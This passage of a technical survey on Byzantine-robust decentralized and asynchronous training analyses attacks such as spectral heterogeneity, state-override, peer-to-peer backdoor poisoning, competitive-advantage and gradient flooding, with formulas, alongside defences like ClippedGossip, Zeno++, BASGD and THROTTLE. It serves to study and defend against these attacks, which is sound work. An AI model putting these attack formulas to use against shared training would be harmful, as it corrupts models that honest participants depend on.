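He and colleagues used dissensus to test their own defence, ClippedGossip, on the dumbbell network. They placed attackers at matching positions in both cliques and raised the Byzantine weight b while keeping the network's connectivity and the nodes' data the same. Without attackers, ClippedGossip had kept the two cliques in agreement, but under attack accuracy fell sharply as b rose. At high b, the average of all honest models performed worse than the average within either clique, because the cliques had settled on different solutions and averaging two good neural networks can produce a bad one.

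### Pushing along the weakest cut

Gaucher and colleagues point out that the dissensus attack maximizes disagreement only in the short term. They measure disagreement by Σ w_ij ‖x_i − x_j‖², summed over pairs of honest nodes. If the mixing steps are small, the dissensus push raises this sum the most in the next round, but most of that push soon disappears over the many rounds of mixing in training.

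The reason lies in the eigenvectors of the honest network's Laplacian matrix L, each of which describes a pattern of disagreement. One round of gossip multiplies a pattern with eigenvalue μ by 1 − ημ, where η is the mixing step, so patterns with small μ last longest. The dissensus direction is L times the current models, which multiplies each pattern by its μ and so gives more weight to patterns that fade quickly. In the honest ring of twenty nodes described earlier, dissensus weights the pattern that alternates from node to node about 41 times as heavily as the one that separates the two halves of the ring. After ten rounds of plain gossip, about 1/59,000 of the alternating pattern is left, compared with 72% of the other.

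Gaucher and colleagues' spectral heterogeneity attack pushes only along the pattern that lasts longest. This is the eigenvector that belongs to μ2, called the Fiedler vector, and it assigns a number e_i to each honest node. The signs of these numbers typically divide the network at its weakest cut, so in a dumbbell one clique is positive and the other negative. The attackers compute

c = Σ_k e_k x_k,

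which is roughly the difference between the models on the two sides, and send node i the vector x_i + s_i · e_i · c. The scale s_i is small enough to get past the defence. One side is pushed along c and the other side against it, round after round, and the few links across the cut are slow to undo this. The attackers need to know the whole honest network and every honest model, whereas for dissensus they need only the models and weights around each victim.

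Gaucher and colleagues' test with 26 honest nodes, in which CS+ held up well, also included the trimmed sum, IOS and ClippedGossip with its practical radius. After 300 steps, the spectral heterogeneity attack had done more damage to these three defences than dissensus or A Little Is Enough. They suggest that connectivity was the main limit on robustness because the learning task was easy, which favours an attack on the network's weakest cut. On a harder task, attacks hidden in the gradient noise might be relatively more effective.

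### Peers compared with clients of a server

In *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) answer no and argue that a Byzantine peer has four advantages over a Byzantine client of a trusted server.

- It has more influence. A client contributes 1/n of the server's average, but a peer contributes a much larger share to a neighbour that has few others.
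- It can pick a victim. A client's update affects everyone through the shared model, while a peer can attack one node and leave the rest alone.
- It can equivocate.
- It sees individual models. A client sees only the server's average, while a peer sees each neighbour's model and can often connect to more neighbours to see more.

They turned these advantages into two attacks. In the state-override attack, the Byzantine node cancels everything its neighbour i would have learned and substitutes a model of its choice, θ. It does this by sending

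(θ − Σ_j w_ij x_j)/w_iB,

where j runs over the honest models that node i averages, including its own, and w_iB is the weight that node i gives to the attacker. The sandtrap attack sets θ to the victim's own model, which isolates it, while the other nodes receive an average that leaves out the victim.

A plain average fails immediately against both attacks, so Raynal and colleagues tested ClippedGossip, with eight honest nodes and one attacker on torus and dumbbell networks. They divided the digits among the nodes by class and set θ to a model of all zeros. The table gives percentage accuracy after 300 passes of training.

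| Network and clipping radius | No attack | State-override | Sandtrap, victim | Sandtrap, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torus, ideal radius | 83.9 | 9.8 | 15.4 | 62.1 |
| Torus, fixed radius | 87.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 49.4 |
| Dumbbell, ideal radius | 62.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.3 |
| Dumbbell, fixed radius | 80.8 | 9.8 | 9.0 | 35.3 |

The state-override attack replaced every honest model within 150 passes. It worked faster against the ideal radius, even though that is the one with a proof. The ideal radius grows with the distances between honest models. The attack drove them apart, which made the radius up to 1,000 times larger than in normal training and let the attacker move the models further.

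Raynal and colleagues conclude that ClippedGossip does not deliver its proven robustness, and say that their networks met all its assumptions. Gaucher and colleagues' limits suggest that the networks may instead have been too poorly connected for a guarantee. If every link has weight 1, removing one node from a three-by-three torus leaves an honest network with μ2 = 2, and b is 1. No algorithm can have a guarantee based on these two numbers when 2b = μ2, as it does here, and CS+ would need μ2 above 4. A dumbbell with two cliques of four is much worse, with a μ2 of at most 0.5. The condition that He and colleagues give for ClippedGossip contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to check whether the networks qualified. Even where their guarantee applies, it allows a large permanent error if each node has different digits. The attacks therefore show that small sparse networks are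 fragile, but they don't contradict the theory.

The claim that decentralized learning is less robust on every network depends on a different experiment. Raynal and colleagues connected all nine nodes to each other, so that the attacker had the same influence as a client would have with a server, and used plain averaging. The attacker sent each node a copy of that node's own model with 5% noise. With a server, it could only send a noisy version of the overall average. The peers' accuracy fell below that of the server's model. But the attack had no effect when the nodes used ClippedGossip or a geometric median instead. Accuracy then stayed above 75%, and the results were almost the same with and without a server, although both rules failed when the nodes were connected in a ring.

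The known limits also point to a real but smaller gap, since a median on a server tolerates any minority of attackers, while robust gossip on a complete network tolerates only fewer than a third. If something prevents equivocation, El-Mhamdi and colleagues' trimmed-mean algorithm with a clock closes this gap but needs more messages. The comparison also assumes an honest server, because a Byzantine server could send every client any model.

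### Backdoors from a few well-connected peers

Some attacks work without equivocation. In *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023), each attacker trained on data in which half the images carried a hidden mark and a false label. The attacker then multiplied its update by ten and sent the same result to all its neighbours.

The main test used 60 peers with an average of 12 neighbours each, and placed three attackers on the nodes with the highest PageRank, a measure of how central a node is. The final models classified 97% of ordinary digits correctly but assigned 99% of marked images to the attackers' chosen class. Central placement mostly made the attack faster. While accuracy on ordinary digits was still between 90% and 93%, the backdoor worked about twice as often as with randomly placed attackers, but by the end random placement was also highly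 successful. Attackers who could see only a fifth of the network reached a 98% success rate. Networks with a few heavily connected hubs were the most vulnerable.

Syros and colleagues then doubled the number of attackers to six and tried standard defences. A trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest values had no effect, but this was a weak test because many honest nodes probably had more than one attacker among their neighbours. Clipping all updates to a length of 0.25 cut the backdoor's success to 40% but greatly reduced accuracy. Looser clipping hardly helped.

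The defence that worked clips neighbours' updates to a length of 0.1 and a node's own update to 1. After 200 rounds the backdoor never succeeded, and accuracy was 96%. Like ClippedGossip, this defence relies on the only participant a node can trust, itself. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, the nodes had to leave clipping off for roughly the first 50 rounds, because otherwise their models could not reach a common starting point. Syros and colleagues leave to future work the case of attackers who know the defence and adapt to it.

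### Attackers who want the better model

A bank that trains a fraud detector with its competitors may want theirs to be worse than its own. *Competitive Advantage Attacks to Decentralized Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and Gong, 2023) studies groups of selfish participants who share honest models among themselves and send tailored false models to everyone else.

They can't simply ruin the victims' models, because they want to go on learning from them. Let x_i be the victim's model before averaging, y_i the average it would reach with honest participants only, and x̂_i its actual result. The attackers minimise

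‖x̂_i − x_i‖² − λ‖x̂_i − y_i‖².

The first term keeps the victim close to its own model, so that it continues to send useful updates. The second drives it away from what it should have learned, and λ sets the balance. For λ below 1, the best result for the attackers is

x̂_i = x_i + (λ/(1 − λ)) · (x_i − y_i),

or the nearest value that the victim's aggregation rule allows. With λ = 0 the victim stays at its own model, as in dissensus with ε_i = 1. A higher λ pushes it past its own model and away from the others.

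Robust rules limit how far attackers can shift the result, but still leave them a wide range. If 14 honest and 6 selfish participants use a coordinate-wise median, the attackers can place each parameter anywhere between the midpoint of the fourth- and fifth-smallest honest values and the midpoint of the fourth- and fifth-largest. Jia and colleagues derive the exact messages attackers should send against the plain average, the median and the trimmed mean. The attackers begin only when their training loss levels off, because they gain nothing from victims who haven't learned anything.

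With those 20 participants, CIFAR-10 and a trimmed mean, the selfish group reached 59.7% accuracy and the others 48.4%. The gap was 11.9 percentage points with a median and 15.0 with a plain average. On two other datasets, the gap ranged from 4.5 to 15.2 points across the same three rules. An older attack that pushes victims' models as far off course as possible produced a gap of only 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, because the attackers then learned from the models they had damaged.

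If all 20 had been honest, they would have reached 64.4% with the trimmed mean, so the selfish group gave up almost five points to get ahead of its victims. It still did better than the 50.5% it would have reached by training alone. The victims would have reached 57.8% without the selfish group, so they would have been better off excluding it.

Jia and colleagues assume that n is at least 3f + 1, and in their main setting every peer can reach every other peer. Reliable broadcast works under these conditions and would force each attacker to send the same model to every peer. It is not among the seven aggregation rules they consider.

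### Catching equivocation or living with it

The simplest way to catch an equivocator is for its neighbours to compare what they received. Each sender signs a hash of its vector together with the round number, and recipients pass the signed hashes on. A hash is short and commits the sender to one vector, because finding a second vector with the same hash is infeasible. As with the generals' signed orders, two different hashes signed by one sender for the same round prove that it equivocated.

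This adds little traffic. Each node sends each neighbour one extra message containing about 100 bytes for every hash and signature. By comparison, the parameters of ResNet-50 take up about 92 megabytes at four bytes each.

Comparing hashes detects the attack immediately only if two recipients who were told different things share a direct link. In a ring of twenty nodes with one attacker, the honest path between the attacker's two neighbours is 18 links long. The first honest node to see both hashes is in the middle, nine links from each neighbour. The nodes must either wait for nine exchanges in every round or use vectors that may turn out to be false. Every node also needs an identity that the others can verify, which He and colleagues rule out on general networks.

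Hashes can also make tailored attacks harder to compute. If all nodes must send their hashes before anyone reveals a vector, an attacker has to commit to its message before it sees the current models of its victim's neighbours. The attacker can still estimate those models from the previous round. The scheme also adds an exchange to every round.

Broadcast prevents equivocation from having any effect. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026) combines reliable broadcast with a vote on which updates to include, so that all honest nodes average the same set. If a node equivocates, its vector is left out of the average and its weight in later rounds falls to zero. When attackers equivocated, the accuracy of the paper's system, DFL-C, stayed close to that of training with a server.

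DFL-C requires a link between every two nodes and at least 3f + 1 nodes, and each node sends on the order of n² messages per round. Li and colleagues tested it on 4 to 13 nodes. Agreement took tens of milliseconds for a small network, LeNet-5, but seconds to tens of seconds for ResNet models. They describe this delay as minimal compared with training time. That is true on their Raspberry Pi computers, where a training round took one to four hours, but on their GPUs a training round took only 3 to 10 seconds.

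When peers held different data and attackers flipped labels, DFL-C reached 68% accuracy on pictures of clothing, while BALANCE, which rejects distant models, averaged 55%. Some of this lead probably comes from DFL-C's wider communication, since each BALANCE node received models from only five neighbours in a group of ten.

Robust gossip, by contrast, doesn't try to detect equivocation. Its guarantee limits the error at each node whatever its Byzantine neighbours send, so it holds even if they send different vectors to other nodes. Li and colleagues write that ClippedGossip does not handle equivocation, but He and colleagues' threat model explicitly allows a different message on every link. Robust gossip needs no signatures or extra messages, but it has the permanent error and drift described earlier, and an unidentified attacker can continue for the whole run.

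| Reply | Extra messages per round | Connectivity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours compare signed hashes once | One short message each way on every link | A direct link between recipients who were told different things |
| Signed hashes travel through the network | The same, repeated until the hashes meet | Connected honest nodes and known identities |
| Reliable broadcast of every vector | Order n³ in total | A link between every two nodes, and n ≥ 3f + 1 |
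| CS+ | None | μ2 greater than 4b |

Colluding attackers can avoid the first three checks. Two Byzantine nodes on opposite sides of a weak cut can each send a single model to all their neighbours, one pushing its side along c and the other pushing its side against c. Neither node equivocates, so comparing messages does not expose them. Reliable broadcast would keep the two false models from dividing the network by delivering both to everyone, but the nodes would still need a robust rule to limit the models' effect on the average. The guarantee for CS+ also covers this case, because it depends only on the weight of the attackers' links.

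## Late updates and attackers who control timing

Comparing signed hashes works only if nodes train in rounds. Asynchronous SGD has no rounds, so fast workers never wait for slow ones. In its usual form, a trusted server sends out the models, so equivocation is no longer a danger. However, attackers can choose when to send their updates.

A gradient's staleness depends on the workers' speeds. With ten equally fast workers, each gradient is nine updates old. If one of the ten takes ten times as long as the others, its gradients are 90 updates old.

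### How honest delays hide attacks

A late gradient from an honest worker can be identical to a false one from an attacker. For example, suppose a model has one parameter x and the loss x²/2, so the gradient at x is x and the best value is 0. An honest worker reads the model at x = 2 and computes the gradient 2. By the time this gradient arrives, other updates have moved the model to −0.2, where the correct gradient is −0.2. Applying the late gradient pushes the model further from 0. An attacker using the common attack of sending −10 times the correct gradient would also send 2, so the server can't distinguish the two gradients by their values.

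The server could estimate how much the gradient should have changed in the meantime, but the estimate depends on the curvature of the loss. Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018), in *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)*, note that the matrix describing the curvature has d² entries, where d is the number of parameters, which comes to a trillion entries for a model with a million parameters.

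In a synchronous round, the server can compare each worker's gradient with the others. A server that updates on every arrival has only one gradient at a time, so taking the median would return that gradient unchanged. Collecting the last few arrivals does not solve the problem because, as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Zeno++*, they could all come from the same Byzantine worker.

### Three timing threats

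An attacker can send a harmful vector that could plausibly be an honest gradient computed on an old model. The more staleness the server accepts, the wider the range of vectors the attacker can pass off as honest.

An attacker can compute a correct gradient and deliberately hold it back until it does harm. A server that recomputed this gradient on the old model would find no error. Gorbunov and colleagues tested their protocol for volunteers against such an attack, with 7 of 16 peers sending gradients 1,000 steps late. Their protocol is synchronous and a public random seed determines each peer's batch, so a validator can recompute the gradient on the current model and find that a late one does not match. In asynchronous training, the same check would also reject slow but honest workers.

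**Flooding.** The attacker sends more updates than anyone else. Suppose nine honest workers each send one gradient per second, and one attacker sends ten. The attacker is one worker in ten but supplies 10 of every 19 updates, which is a majority. More generally, if f of n workers are Byzantine and each sends r times as often as an honest worker, their share of the updates is

fr/(fr + n − f),

which exceeds one half once r is greater than (n − f)/f. A single attacker among 100 workers has to be more than 99 times as fast as the others. This may be feasible for an attacker that skips the computation, since only its network connection then limits its speed.

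Damaskinos and colleagues proved that no method can tolerate even one Byzantine worker if honest workers' delays have no upper limit and the server accepts any number of successive gradients from one worker. The server might then receive gradients only from the attacker for as long as the attacker likes. The defences below differ mainly in how they prevent this.

### Kardam

Damaskinos and colleagues' own defence, Kardam, was the first for asynchronous SGD. It has two filters and a rule for old gradients.

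1. The Lipschitz filter checks how fast the gradient changes. The server divides the distance between the new gradient and the last one it applied by the distance that the model has just moved. It compares this ratio with similar ratios that the workers report for their own successive gradients. If the new ratio is higher than the (n − f)th smallest of these, the server rejects the gradient.
2. The frequency filter looks at the workers behind the last 2f accepted gradients and the new one. If any f workers together account for more than f of these 2f + 1 gradients, the server rejects the new one.
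3. The server multiplies each accepted gradient by a factor that shrinks with its staleness s, such as 1/(1 + s) or e^(−0.2s). A gradient that is 12 updates old then counts for 8% or 9% of its full value.

In the example above, suppose the last update applied the gradient −0.4 and moved the model from −0.4 to −0.2. A fresh gradient of −0.2 has a ratio of 0.2/0.2 = 1, which is normal for this loss. The gradient of 2 has a ratio of 2.4/0.2 = 12, so the server rejects it whether it is false or merely late. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can exclude honest workers that are unusually fast or slow.

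With f = 3, the frequency filter lets no three workers supply more than three of any seven successive gradients. All seven must therefore come from different workers, because if one worker appeared twice, it and two others would have supplied four. In the flooding example, where f = 1, the filter cuts the attacker's share from 10/19 to at most a third. But with f = 3, if three of ten workers stay silent, the other seven have to take turns, and training slows to the pace of the slowest. Damaskinos and colleagues leave open whether the filter is too harsh for asynchronous training.

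Kardam's guarantee requires slightly more than 3f workers and assumes that all honest workers have the same data distribution. Its convergence rate bound includes a permanent error that grows with the number of parameters. Attackers can also send harmless gradients with very low Lipschitz ratios, which lowers the filter's threshold and makes it reject more honest gradients. For ten workers and f = 3, Damaskinos and colleagues calculate that between 57% and 70% of honest updates still pass the filter.

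In its designers' experiments, Kardam rejected every false gradient when three of ten workers sent the true gradient multiplied by −10. Xie and colleagues tested the same attack with four or eight attackers among ten workers, which is more than Kardam is designed for. They found that Kardam also rejected nearly 99% of the correct gradients and that the result was worse than training on a small dataset at the server. Otsuka and colleagues later tested it on handwritten digits with 20 workers and no attack. Its best accuracy was 70%, while the other methods reached 98% or 99%, so the filters seem to discard too much even without an attack.

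The damping rule has held up better. Damaskinos and colleagues tested asynchronous SGD on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with gradients that were 12 updates old on average. Training diverged without damping and converged with it. The test included no attackers.

### Zeno++

Xie and colleagues give the server a small set of clean data, so that it can judge each gradient without comparing it to others.

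1. The server computes the gradient v of the loss on a batch of its own data, and recomputes it at least every k updates.
2. When a gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v. Call the result g.
3. It accepts g if η⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −ηε, where ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product and ρ and ε are settings.
4. It then updates the model by x ← x − η · g.

The left side of the test estimates how much the update would reduce the loss on the clean data, minus a penalty for long steps. Because g and v have the same length, the test depends only on the angle between them, and the server accepts g if

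cos(angle) ≥ ρ/η − ε/‖v‖².

Xie and colleagues used η = 0.1, ρ = 0.002 and ε = 0.1. If v has length 1, the server accepts any gradient within about 95 degrees of v, so it rejects only those that clearly point the wrong way. If v is shorter than about 0.31, it accepts every gradient, but each can then move the model only a little.

This test covers all three timing threats because it checks what an update would do to the current model, not who sent it or when. It rejects a true gradient that has become harmful just as it rejects a false one. Even in a flood of gradients, the accepted ones must reduce the loss on the clean data, at least approximately. The guarantee therefore sets no limit on staleness or the number of Byzantine workers, and the server doesn't need to know who the workers are. However, the guarantee does require that the clean data resemble the training data and that v be recent.

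Xie and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with ten workers and set aside 2,500 of the 50,000 training images for the server. Even when eight workers sent −10 times the true gradient, the model made reasonable progress and did much better than one trained on the 2,500 images alone. However, the server also rejected about half of the correct gradients.

The main drawback is that the server needs clean data. In federated learning, storing users' data at the server endangers their privacy and may be illegal. Xie and colleagues suggest getting the data from a trusted third party, or from trusted workers who add noise to protect privacy. If users have very different data, a small sample may not represent them, and the server would then reject honest updates from users whose data is unusual.

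### Buffers that restore a batch

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) presents BASGD, a method that needs no data at the server. The server has B buffers and assigns each worker to one of them by the worker's number.

1. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the average in that worker's buffer and immediately sends the worker the latest model.
2. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies a robust rule, such as the median or trimmed mean, to the B averages.
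3. It updates the model with the result and empties the buffers.

In the flooding example, three buffers are enough to protect the median against one attacker. All ten of the attacker's gradients go into the same buffer, so they corrupt only one of the three values, and the median still lies between the two honest ones. However, the honest workers that share the attacker's buffer lose their influence.

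The number of buffers determines how asynchronous the method is. With one buffer, BASGD is ordinary asynchronous SGD, and with one buffer per worker, the server has to hear from every worker before each update. To tolerate r Byzantine workers, Yang and Li suggest 2r + 1 buffers for the median. The server would wait forever if all the workers assigned to a buffer went offline, so after a set time without an update it empties all buffers and reassigns the active workers to them.

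In Yang and Li's theorems, r includes both Byzantine workers and honest workers whose staleness exceeds a limit τ_max. With r = 3, if bad connections push two honest workers past the limit, the theorems tolerate only one attacker. Because of the limit, an attacker gains no more by delaying true gradients for a long time than by sending false ones. After T updates, the bound on the average squared gradient is the sum of a constant, which depends on the robust rule, and a term proportional to τ_max/√T. For ordinary asynchronous SGD, the delay adds only a term of order τ_max/T. Yang and Li leave open whether their bound can be improved.

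In BASGDm, workers send momentum instead of gradients. This is meant to resist attacks that stay close to the honest values or are based on them, such as A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation.

### Counting updates instead of workers

Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, argue that the number of Byzantine workers is the wrong measure for asynchronous training, because fast workers have more influence than slow ones. They assume instead that λ, the fraction of updates so far that came from Byzantine workers, stays below one half throughout training.

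The server stores the latest vector from each worker and counts how many updates each has sent. When an update arrives, the server replaces that worker's vector and applies a robust rule to all the stored vectors, weighting each by its worker's count. One such rule is the weighted median, the value at which the running total of the weights passes half the total. An extra step can then discard the vectors farthest from the rule's result, up to a share λ of the total weight, and average the rest.

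Frequent senders deserve more weight because their vectors are more accurate. Each worker uses a form of momentum that draws on its entire history. On its s-th update, it sends

m ← g + (1 − 1/s) · (m − g′),

where g is the gradient on the current model and g′ is the gradient on the model it used last time, both computed on the same batch. Subtracting g′ removes the part of the old momentum that belongs to the old model. The squared error of m then falls in proportion to 1/s. The server also has workers compute gradients on a running average of its models, which changes little from one update to the next, so late gradients are less out of date.

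The result is the strongest guarantee among these methods. After T updates, the loss exceeds its minimum by an amount of order √((1 + cn)/T), which goes to zero as T grows even if some updates are Byzantine. Here c measures the quality of the robust rule and is of order λ if λ is at most one third. The guarantee holds for convex losses and identically distributed data, so it does not cover neural networks. It also assumes that each worker's delays vary only within a fixed factor. The server must store one vector per worker, which takes 400 gigabytes for 100 workers and a model with a billion four-byte parameters.

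In Dahan and Levy's tests on CIFAR-10, weighted rules were more accurate than unweighted ones when 8 of the 17 workers were Byzantine and sent 30% or 40% of the updates. But the attacker in the flooding example breaks their assumption. After one second, its vector has a weight of 10 and the nine honest vectors have a total weight of 9, so the weighted median is whatever the attacker sent. An unweighted median of the same ten vectors would be safe, although the weights make honest training more accurate.

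### THROTTLE

Otsuka and colleagues designed THROTTLE, published in September 2026, to resist flooding. It combines soft throttling, which gives repeated updates from the same worker less and less weight, with a hard restart.

1. All workers start a round from the same model.
2. The server applies each gradient on arrival. A worker's first gradient in the round has weight 1/n, its second 1/q, its third 1/q², and so on, where q is a setting above 1.
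3. Before applying a repeated gradient, the server clips it to a fixed length. For first gradients it uses centred clipping, with the average of the previous round's first gradients as the reference point.
4. When the server has heard from every worker, the round ends. The server discards all computations in progress, sends everyone the current model and resets the weights.

Centred clipping suits this design because the server can clip each gradient separately, and the results still add up to a robust average. The reference point is essential because, as Otsuka and colleagues prove, no rule can be robust if it processes each gradient separately without such information. If all honest gradients are equal, a robust rule must return their shared value whatever the attacker sends, but a sum of separately processed gradients changes when one of its terms does.

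However many gradients a worker sends, their total weight in one round is at most 1/n + 1/(q − 1). With ten workers and q = 1.5, this limit is 2.1.

However, the limit does not keep the attacker in the minority. In the flooding example, the nine honest workers send one gradient each before the round ends, with a total weight of 0.9. The attacker's ten gradients have a total weight of 2.05, which is 69% of the weight in the round. In ordinary asynchronous SGD, the attacker would send 53% of the updates. The attacker's weight stays below 0.9 however much it sends only if q is above 2.25. Throttling works better if one slow worker keeps the round open until the other honest workers have also reached the limit. The attacker's weight is then 2.1 out of a total of 19, or 11%.

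Instead of flooding, an attacker can send nothing. In the algorithm as Otsuka and colleagues define it, a round cannot end until every worker has sent a gradient. If one worker stays silent or crashes, the weights of the others shrink towards zero and training stalls. BASGD avoids this by reassigning its buffers after a time limit.

The main theorem assumes identically distributed data and gradients no longer than G. It bounds the expected squared gradient by several terms that vanish as training continues and one that remains, which is of order

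θ · (c · (f/n) · σ² + f²G²/(q − 1)²).

Here c is the constant of the robust rule, and θ is the number of rounds divided by the total weight of all steps, so it lies between 0 and 1. The first part is the usual error of synchronous robust training. The second part comes from accepting repeated gradients, and momentum alone cannot remove it. As q grows, this second part disappears and THROTTLE becomes a synchronous method. If there are no attackers and q approaches 1, the bound is similar to that of ordinary asynchronous SGD.

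This bound is uninformative for the settings that Otsuka and colleagues tested. With five attackers, f²/(q − 1)² is 2,500 for q = 1.1 and 100 for q = 1.5. Even with the smallest possible θ for 20 workers, the remaining error in the bound is at least 12G² for q = 1.1 and 2.4G² for q = 1.5, but the squared gradient is at most G² by assumption. The evidence for these values of q is therefore experimental.

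The experiments used handwritten digits and five attackers. The detailed configuration lists 20 workers in total, but the main text gives 25. In the flooding tests, the attackers supplied between 33% and 94% of all updates. They sent long vectors pointing either in one fixed direction or in a new random direction each time. THROTTLE kept high accuracy, while several of the older methods deteriorated badly.

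THROTTLE did much worse under inner product manipulation, where the attackers supplied a third of the updates and sent the average of the latest honest updates multiplied by −6. It reached about 60%, compared with 96% for BASGDm and 94% for Dahan and Levy's method with a weighted geometric median. Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding momentum, which both of the other methods use, would narrow the gap. They did not test this attack combined with flooding, which would probably do more damage than either attack alone.

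Soft throttling also helped when there were no attackers. On a least-squares problem with 40 workers and 32,000 gradients, it left an error below 0.00001, compared with 0.00014 for ordinary asynchronous SGD, because throttling allowed larger steps. A worker that slept for 100 times its computing time hardly affected progress per gradient. The comparison does not measure training time, though reducing it is the usual reason to train asynchronously.

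The table shows that Otsuka and colleagues are only partly right to say that earlier theory avoided the problem of flooding by assuming bounded delays or a bounded share of Byzantine updates.

| Method | What limits a flood | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Kardam | No worker counts twice in 2f + 1 accepted gradients | Fewer than a third of workers Byzantine |
| Zeno++ | Each update must fit the server's own gradient | Clean data at the server |
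| BASGD | Each worker fills only one buffer | Few Byzantine or very late workers |
| Weighted aggregation | Nothing, as the theory assumes it away | Less than half of updates Byzantine |
| THROTTLE | Each worker's total weight per round has a limit | Every worker sends something in every round |

The claim is right about Dahan and Levy. Yang and Li do assume bounded delays for most workers, but an attacker cannot increase these delays by flooding, because the server updates only when the buffers without attackers are also full. Damaskinos and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that flooding must be limited, and had built a filter to limit it.

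Every method in the table except Zeno++ also relies on knowing who sent each gradient. An attacker that can create many false identities doesn't need to flood the system with gradients, because each identity gets its own buffer, weight or place in the queue.

### Asynchronous training without a server

Gossip can also be asynchronous. Each peer computes a gradient on its own model, fetches its neighbours' current models when it is ready, mixes them with its own and continues. In 2018, Lian and colleagues published a method for asynchronous training without a server, but it had no defences against Byzantine peers.

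Flooding is less of a problem in peer-to-peer training than with a server. If a peer fetches each neighbour's model once per step, it doesn't matter how often a Byzantine neighbour changes that model. Flooding becomes a problem again if peers send models unasked or can start an exchange themselves, because the attacker then decides how often its victim mixes models.

Differences in speed can shift the average even among honest peers. In the earlier example, neighbours A and B start at 0 and 8, and each moves a quarter of the way towards the other's value when it fetches. If both fetch at the same moment, their average stays at 4. But if A fetches three times for each time B does, A moves to 2, 3.5 and 4.6 before B moves to 7.2, and they eventually agree at about 6.8. The peer that mixes less often has more influence on the result, so an attacker could shift the average by slowing down some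 honest peers' connections, without sending any false values. The guarantee for robust gossip does not apply here because it relies on a balance between the two ends of each link, which unequal speeds break.

Equivocation also becomes harder to prove. An honest peer's model keeps changing, so two neighbours who ask for it at different moments should receive different models. Peers could number and sign each version, and two different models signed by the same peer with the same number would still prove equivocation, but an attacker can give every model it sends a new number and pose as a very fast peer.

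Distance-based rules have a related problem, since a slow honest neighbour's model may be far from the others simply because it is old. BALANCE would also need a new schedule, because the distance it permits shrinks as a round count shared by all peers increases.

The guarantees for ClippedGossip and robust gossip assume that all nodes combine their models with their neighbors' in synchronized rounds. El-Mhamdi and colleagues' averaging agreement needs no clock, but its nodes still number their rounds, and it does not work on sparse networks. None of these results covers a sparse network where each peer trains at its own pace.

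## Replacing one trusted server with several untrusted ones

A robust rule works only if the machine that applies it is honest. A Byzantine server can skip the median and send the workers any model, and a server that crashes stops the training. Several designs therefore divide the server's job among machines that nobody has to trust individually. This helps only if the machines fail independently. If one company runs every copy with the same software, a single break-in may corrupt them all.

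### The cost of exact copies

The classical method is state machine replication. All copies of the server start in the same state and use consensus to apply the same updates in the same order, so together they behave like one reliable machine. This works well for small updates such as database entries, but in training each update is as large as the model.

ResNet-200 is an image classifier whose 63 million parameters take up 239 megabytes. If four servers train it using the simplest form of reliable broadcast, each worker sends its gradient to all four, and each server sends the other three an echo and a "ready" message, both containing the full gradient. That makes 28 copies, or 6.7 gigabytes, per worker. With 20 workers, each step moves 134 gigabytes, compared with 4.8 gigabytes if the workers send their gradients to a single trusted server. Hashes or coded fragments would reduce the volume,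 but the servers would still need several exchanges before every update.

*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* adds that state machine replication requires several workers to process the same batch, which is a problem if the data are private.

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) argue in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* that the honest servers' models can differ slightly during training, because training only has to end with a good model.

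### GuanYu and ByzSGD

The 2022 survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* credits GuanYu as the first algorithm to tolerate, in theory, both Byzantine servers and Byzantine workers. GuanYu needed three exchanges per step instead of the usual two, and its proof assumed that the honest servers' models stay within a fixed distance of each other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues later combined GuanYu with a faster synchronous variant, LiuBei, under the name ByzSGD, and replaced the assumption with a procedure that keeps the models close.

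In ByzSGD, all servers start with the same model.

1. Each server sends its model to all workers.
2. Each worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the first models to arrive, computes a gradient at the result and sends it to all servers.
3. Each server applies minimum-diameter averaging, which averages the tightest group of vectors, to the first gradients to arrive. It then updates its own model.
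4. Every T steps, the servers also send each other their models, and each server takes the median of those it receives.

Most steps skip the last exchange and need only the usual two. In an asynchronous network, ByzSGD requires 3f + 1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine workers. To tolerate f Byzantine servers, it requires 3f + 2 servers, one more than the 3f + 1 usually needed for agreement.

The extra server lets the median pull honest models together. With four servers, one of them Byzantine, each can wait for only three models. A server at 0 may receive 0, 1 and a false −5, and a server at 1 may receive 0, 1 and a false 5. Their medians are 0 and 1, so neither moves. With five servers, each waits for four models, and the median is the midpoint of the middle two. If the honest models are 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1, the server at 0 might receive −5, 0, 0.4 and 1 and move to 0.2, while the server at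 1 might receive 0, 0.6, 1 and 5 and move to 0.8.

Even so, an attacker who controls timing could prevent agreement. Suppose four honest servers hold the models 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the attacker delays messages so that each server receives both models equal to its own but only one of the other two. The attacker also sends −5 to the servers at 0 and 5 to the servers at 1. The median of −5, 0, 0 and 1 is 0, and the median of 0, 1, 1 and 5 is 1, so no server changes its model. The proof rules this out by assuming that every possible pattern of deliveries has at least some fixed positive probability. ByzSGD sets no limit on delays, but because of this assumption its guarantee covers a weaker attacker than the one in averaging agreement, who can delay any message at will.

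### How far honest servers drift apart

If all workers are honest and every gradient arrives, the servers compute identical updates and their models stay equal. A Byzantine worker can make the models differ by equivocating, which means sending different gradients to different servers. Suppose three honest workers send gradients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 to two servers, and a Byzantine worker sends 0.7 to the first server and 1.3 to the second. If each server averages the three gradients that are closest together, the first averages 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 to get 0.83, and the second averages 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3 to get 1.17. The attacker can repeat this at every step.

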